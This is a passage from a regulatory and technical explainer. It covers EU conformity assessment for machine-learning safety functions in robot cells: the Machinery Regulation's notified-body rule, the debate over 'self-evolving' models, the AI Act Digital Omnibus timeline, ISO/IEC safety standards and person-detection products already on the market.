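The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for six categories of product, listed in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023). Two concern machine learning. One covers safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". The other covers machines with embedded systems of this kind that haven't been sold separately.

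Manufacturers must always use a notified body for these categories. According to European Commission minutes, this applies even if they follow harmonised standards.

When an integrator builds a learned detection system into the bracket cell, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) recommend that the notified body assess only that system. The integrator can declare the conformity of the rest of the cell without an outside assessment. A certificate is valid for at most five years from issue, so the system's maker has to renew it to keep selling the system after that.

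The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and experts disagree about whether the term includes frozen models. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because a model's behaviour evolved during training and can remain unpredictable afterwards. Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* uses a similar working definition, which covers learning before and during operation. Both organisations offer services for such systems, so they have a commercial interest in the broad interpretation.

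The wording gives some support to a narrower reading. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. If every trained model were self-evolving, listing self-evolving behaviour separately would add nothing. Annex III of the Regulation, which IBF Solutions quotes, also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour after they have placed it on the market, and a frozen model has no such evolution.

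The narrow interpretation fits the rule's wording better, but the broad one is probably closer to its purpose. The Danish institute attributes the rule to concerns about dependence on data, opacity and autonomy. A frozen model is no easier to understand, and it can still miss a person in an unfamiliar suit.

The dispute may make little difference at first for a detection camera sold as a safety component. Like a scanner, such a camera would probably be among the products that makers may assess themselves only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission minutes record concerns that existing standards cover AI only partially, so the maker would probably need a notified body either way. The dispute matters more to an integrator who builds a frozen model into a single cell, because under the narrow interpretation the integrator could declare the cell's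 conformity without any outside assessment of the model.

The official guide to the Regulation may settle part of the question. One of its drafting groups covers AI-based safety functions, but IBF Solutions reports that the editorial group had not fully approved the draft as of October 2026. Until the text is agreed, the safest choice is to ask a notified body before development begins.

### The AI Act and machinery law after July 2026

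Learned safety functions also fall under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems include rules on training data, documentation and risk management. Under the original arrangement, these requirements would have applied directly to many learned safety functions, in addition to those of the Machinery Regulation.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws, so only a few of the AI Act's articles now apply to machinery directly. The Commission must instead add the relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers the main law gives it.

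| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including compulsory outside assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery to apply |

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French organisation EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer should, in principle, no longer need separate assessments under both laws. EUROGIP stresses that the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, and that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

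For up to 18 months, manufacturers of learned safety functions may therefore need a notified body's approval before the detailed AI requirements exist. The general health and safety requirements already apply during this time. Until equivalent standards for machinery are available, manufacturers may also use harmonised standards adopted under the AI Act, if those are ready.

The Omnibus also clarifies which AI systems count as safety components. A system used only for convenience or to optimise performance doesn't count unless its failure would endanger people. A model that slows the bracket robot early so that fewer people trigger the scanner's stop should therefore not count, as long as the scanner still protects everyone if the model fails.

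Another new provision could help makers collect evidence. Member states may allow tests of high-risk AI in machinery under real working conditions before it goes on sale, following a plan agreed with the authorities. A maker could use such tests to collect images from several factories and record when the model would have failed, while a conventional safeguard protected people.

### Technical standards for learned safety functions

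The main international document so far is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It describes properties, risk factors and methods that apply when AI is used inside a safety function (as with learned person detection), in equipment that conventional safety functions keep safe (as with the adaptive controllers described earlier), or to design safety functions. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements that a product could be certified against.

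ISO and IEC are developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts. They list the first part as requirements. The second gives guidance on the same three uses and, according to BSI, the British standards body, includes specific details on machine learning. The third contains examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft, an early version that can still change considerably, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

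Kurzidem and colleagues, whose institute contributes to the new specification, consider it the most promising of the upcoming standards but note that developers can't apply it yet. They therefore borrowed a procedure from ISO/PAS 8800, which was written for the car industry. Developers define the safety requirements, collect data, choose a model, test it and correct its weaknesses, then repeat these steps until the evidence is sufficient. The procedure gives the work a clear structure but doesn't determine how much evidence a robot cell needs for PL d.

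### What is on the market

Manufacturers already sell person detection based on machine learning for other kinds of machines. SICK's *VISIONARY A-ASSIST* describes a device for mobile outdoor machinery that detects people and objects and measures their distance. On 1 February, the German accident insurers put into effect a test principle for systems that visually distinguish people from objects (DGUV, 2026). It belongs to a series for the construction sector. There, such a system may assist a driver who is still responsible for stopping the machine, but a robot cell has no driver to correct a missed detection.

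It is hard to find a certified learned safety function for factory cells that could serve as a model. The Danish Technological Institute offers to examine safety cameras that detect people around robots, but it doesn't name a product that has passed. The FreeMove system described earlier is certified, but it is not a precedent because its developers explicitly contrasted their algorithms with machine learning.

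A factory considering a certified system should therefore check the operating conditions as carefully as the performance level. A PL d certificate based on upright workers in high-visibility vests wouldn't cover a technician in dark overalls who kneels behind the fixture to clear a jam.
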